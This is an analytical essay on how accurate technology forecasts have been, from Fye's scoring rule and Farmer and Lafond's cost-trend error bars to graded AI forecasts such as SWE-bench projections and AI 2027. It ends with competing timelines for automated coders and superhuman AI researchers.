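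Without a baseline, an easy forecast counts as much as a hard one. Luu, a programmer who scored individual futurists on his blog, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for betting against other people's rash predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge gets 50%, although Luu thinks his general vision of the future was quite accurate. Someone planning a business might learn more from Yegge. Luu found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score, and says Toffler tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

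Fye and colleagues (2013) scored forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year, so a ten-year forecast made in 2000 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Longer forecasts did worse even though the rule gave them more leeway.

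Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, used a much more generous rule in their own study. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s or just after, one of them an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments. They counted a forecast as entirely true if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. They could also give partial credit, for example when a tilt-rotor combat aircraft existed but did not quite match the description. Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy as quite high.

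A 1962 forecast of supersonic airliners would count as entirely true under that rule because of Concorde, but it would fail under a rule that required wide adoption. Kott and Perconti's choice was reasonable, because armies often leave a working weapon unused until they need it. But their result shows that experts can foresee what engineers will manage to build, which is a different skill from foreseeing what people will buy.

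One small study is useful because, unlike most others, it includes predictions of things that would not happen. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to say how much.

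*Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old predictions, finds that futurists were good at predicting what would be feasible but often expected it too soon. Fye and colleagues found that predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late. They also found that experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when, which is mostly what trend lines are used to predict.

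### How fast the error grows

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wide the error bars on a particular trend line should be, which can't be determined from a hit rate. For 53 technologies, they forecast later costs from the data available at various past dates, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

Coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890, after inflation. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, while solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82, in 2013 dollars. For several decades, experts' cost forecasts for American nuclear plants were about a third of the true figure.

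There are two ways to think about a noisy trend. In one, the trend is a fixed line and each year's measurement lands a little above or below it. A bad year then has no effect on the next. In the other, which Farmer and Lafond found to be more accurate, each year's change starts from wherever the last one ended:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change, called the drift, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. This is a random walk with drift, so shocks accumulate and the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line after an unusual year.

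Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. The *τ* shocks still to come add a variance of *K*²*τ*. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that same mistake in each of the *τ* years, which adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together, the variance of the error is

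*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With seven yearly changes and a forecast three years ahead, the expected squared error is *K*²(3 + 9/7), or 4.29*K*², where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The typical error is the square root of this, about 2.07*K*. For a ten-year forecast from the same data, the typical error is 4.9*K*.

METR's chart also covers about seven years, so the formula gives a rough idea of how uncertain a three-year extension should be. It is only an illustration, because a time horizon isn't a cost. The horizon has grown by an average factor of 3.6 a year since 2019, or just under two doublings, but by over four doublings a year since 2024, so a yearly shock of one doubling seems reasonable. Extending the trend line three more years at the average rate would multiply the horizon by 47, but the formula gives a 95% range from about three to nearly 800.

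The true range is wider, because the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same seven changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, corrects for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 1.5 for *m* = 7. Farmer and Lafond also had to allow for shocks that tend to go the same way in successive years and so make large misses more common.

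Farmer and Lafond are nevertheless fairly optimistic about trend lines. Their data contain clear examples of trends breaking, but the breaks were not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. Using data to 2013, they estimated only about a 5% chance that the price of solar panels would be as high in 2030 as in 2013. Such a forecast is useful even if it can't give a precise price.

Forecasting costs from total production instead of time does not seem to help much. The follow-up compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. When one method predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. AI forecasters who use computing power instead of the date may also gain little accuracy, although AI abilities do not necessarily behave like solar panel prices.

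### Forecasts that a trend would stop

People who expected a plateau have also been wrong. Scott Alexander cites official forecasts of solar power and birth rates, which are good examples because the forecasters were professionals with plenty of data.

For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual additions of solar power staying roughly level. Actual additions rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to around 600 in 2024, doubling about every 2.7 years. The agency replied to critics that its scenarios described the effect of existing policies and were not forecasts, though many readers treated them as forecasts. The price of panels had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980, which was a reason to expect more growth.

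United Nations projections long assumed that very low birth rates would soon stabilise and then recover somewhat, but South Korea's kept falling, from about 1.2 children per woman in 2010 to 0.72 in 2023. The assumption had some basis, since a birth rate cannot fall below zero and a country with a shrinking population has reasons to encourage people to have children. But forecasters could not use either fact to predict when the fall would end.

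Alexander picked these cases knowing the outcome, so they cannot show how often trends continue. Farmer and Lafond's sample of 53 technologies is much better evidence of that, but it includes only technologies with available records, and people may be less likely to keep records of a technology that failed.

### Seventy years of automatic programming

Forecasts that computers would take over programming are nearly as old as programming. In 1954, John Backus's team at IBM described their plans for FORTRAN, a language that would let scientists write formulas much as they did on paper and have the computer translate them into machine instructions. The team expected FORTRAN to virtually eliminate coding and debugging and to cut the cost of solving a problem by more than half.

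FORTRAN appeared in 1957 and removed most of what programmers then called coding, but they still had to debug. Programs also became cheaper to write, which made more of them worth writing, so demand for programmers grew. Whether the forecast was right therefore depends on whether "coding" means the work programmers did in 1954 or whatever work they do at a given time. The same ambiguity is behind Parnas's complaint about the phrase "automatic programming".

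Herbert Simon, whose chess forecast came true thirty years late, made bolder forecasts. In 1960 he thought programmers were more likely to die out as an occupation than to become powerful, because computers would learn to program themselves. In a book published in 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, that forecast had until 1991 to come true.

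James Martin, a popular writer on computing, argued in his 1981 book *Application Development Without Programmers* that the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers, so most computers would have to do at least some of their work without programmers. He expected office workers to build what they needed with simpler tools. Many did, mainly in spreadsheets, and Martin deserves considerable credit for predicting this. But companies kept hiring programmers for larger systems, and spreadsheets full of errors became a problem.

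In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked more systematically at 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level systems. More than a third of the 95 put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had passed were much like those whose dates were still to come. If forecasters keep putting human-level AI about twenty years away, decade after decade, they are probably not learning much from the progress made in the meantime.

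These failures are a good reason to distrust expert intuition about automatic programming. They are weaker evidence about trend lines, because nobody in 1954, 1965 or 1981 had measured how well machines could program. Forecasters have had such measurements for only the past few years, and some of their predictions can now be checked.

### Recent forecasts that have come due

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues extended the trend in SWE-bench Verified scores and forecast that the best AI agents would score 87% at the start of 2026. They first predicted the rating that people would give future models in head-to-head comparisons, then predicted the benchmark score from that rating. They had tested this kind of method on 38 older models.

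The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, but assuming no change from early 2025 would have been wrong by more than twice as much. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the error. OpenAI's audit implies that a system with no inside knowledge of the flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, so 87% may not have been achievable without that knowledge.

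A panel of experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute instead underestimated progress. It forecast that AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest questions, but AI reached 33%. That is a large error for a short-range forecast, though one benchmark can't show that experts are generally too cautious.

*AI 2027* makes enough specific predictions to be graded in detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace it predicted, and estimated overall progress at roughly 65% of that pace. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%, which means each year of the scenario takes 16 months.

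The forecasters graded themselves, and their score depends on how they average. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave Lifland and Kokotajlo a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider that a worse indicator. The total also combines very different things, such as benchmark scores and spending on data centres. One of the measures furthest behind was how much AI speeds up its own developers' work, which matters most for the rest of the scenario.

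Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a good forecasting record before the group published *AI 2027*. In 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT, he wrote a blog post predicting the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews the post, and Alexander, who is not a neutral judge because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls it almost entirely right. Two of the misses he names were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024. Fye and colleagues' rule is strict enough that both forecasts would fail it, though either would have been useful to a reader in 2021.

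Forecasters have also recently misjudged what a given level of ability would allow AI to do. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the real ratio at about 20 and thought that more than 100 was plausible. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimated horizons only two or three times shorter than METR's, and saw no sign of that gap growing quickly. Naam's gap of 33 times is much larger, but it is for 80% success, while the Redwood figures are for 50%.

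METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised several forecasters. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast in their group, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

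Greenblatt's forecast looks like a clear miss, but nobody has observed the speed-up directly. METR would not be surprised by a true overall speed-up of 1.3, which would make the forecast roughly correct. The estimate is therefore evidence about the forecast, but it is too uncertain to settle the matter as a benchmark score can.

A more ambitious forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, comes due soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test. It called the prediction unlikely to come true but gave Anthropic some credit for making one at all.

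### When an automated coder might arrive

The forecasts people now argue about use several milestones, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different ones.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Kokotajlo, April 2026: median of mid-2028 |
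| Superhuman AI researcher | a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026: likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project, November 2026: 35–65% before 2028 |
| 99% automation of AI research and development | almost the whole of the work, as a share | METR, February 2026: about 2032 |

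AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder in a way that is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a company's engineers produce one unit of software a month without AI and ten with it, while AI alone could produce two. The definition would be met, because the company would rather lose its engineers and produce two units than lose its AI and produce one. But laying off the engineers would cut its output by 80%, so it would keep them. An automated coder in this sense could therefore arrive while human programmers still had plenty of valuable work.

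Kokotajlo has changed his dates considerably. *AI 2027* depicted AI automating programming in 2027, although he says his own forecast was somewhat later at the time. At the end of December 2025, the group published a new model with autonomous coding forecast for the 2030s and superintelligence for 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

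Forecasters are right to change a date when evidence arrives, and those who never do deserve suspicion. But when a date moves by a year or more within a few months, the error bars should be wide enough to reflect that.

The November update concentrates on the superhuman AI researcher. An AI system that could replace all of a company's researchers could almost certainly replace its programmers too, so the update implies an automated coder in 2027 or earlier. Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

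| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to work on | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Trend in how much extra speed-up each point of the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential through the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
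| The group's full model, keeping only simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on data from one company, Anthropic, and some depend on its employees' impressions of their own productivity. Impressions of this kind were badly wrong in METR's first trial. If Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than METR estimated, several of these dates will all move later.

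Another weakness of the full model is that it keeps only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, which treats the estimate as certain. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, and METR's methods would report one 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After such a report, the chance should rise to 20%, but keeping only the matching histories would raise it to 100%. Lifland and colleagues may be right to raise it above 20%, since the original 4% came from a model they now think was wrong and the METR report was not their only evidence. They also found that the dates get later when the simulated histories must match both METR's estimate and a smaller speed-up in May.

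In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a later post on the blog thezvi, Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He quotes Eli Lifland, who had moved his own median from about 2030 to 2027.

Earlier in 2026, Greenblatt expected slower progress. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of what appears to be his post on easy-to-verify tasks, gives an 11% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2026, 27% by the end of 2027 and 39% by the end of 2028, with a median of mid-2031. These odds predate METR's report on Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of what he would forecast now.

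METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures model as too complex. That model then had 33 parameters, while METR's had eight. One of the 33 determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The blogger titotal had found the same weakness in the AI Futures group's earlier model.

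One way around this is to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives programmers instead of the time horizon. Suppose AI now makes a company's programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1, and that the gain doubles every five months. If an automated coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19, the gain must double log₂ 19, or about 4.2, times, which takes 21 months. If programmers are now only 1.2 times as fast, the gain is 0.2 and the same calculation gives 33 months. These answers are a year apart, much closer than 2028 and 2049, but nobody has a good measurement of the present gain, as METR's troubled second trial showed.

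Naam gives no date of his own, but his criticism implies a delay. He finds a hundredfold gap between the original *AI 2027* forecast and real work, which amounts to 6.6 doublings. Closing it would take about two years at one doubling every 3.6 months, or nearly four at one every seven months. If that were the only problem, the delay would be smaller than the revisions AI Futures' forecasters have made to their own forecasts. Naam also makes a stronger claim, that horizons for real work are doubling much more slowly, in which case the delay could be far longer.

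It will be easy to check the timing of the AI Futures forecast for 2027, and Fye and colleagues' rule would allow only four months of leeway for a forecast about a year ahead. But Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they also urge companies to slow down. If companies do, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.
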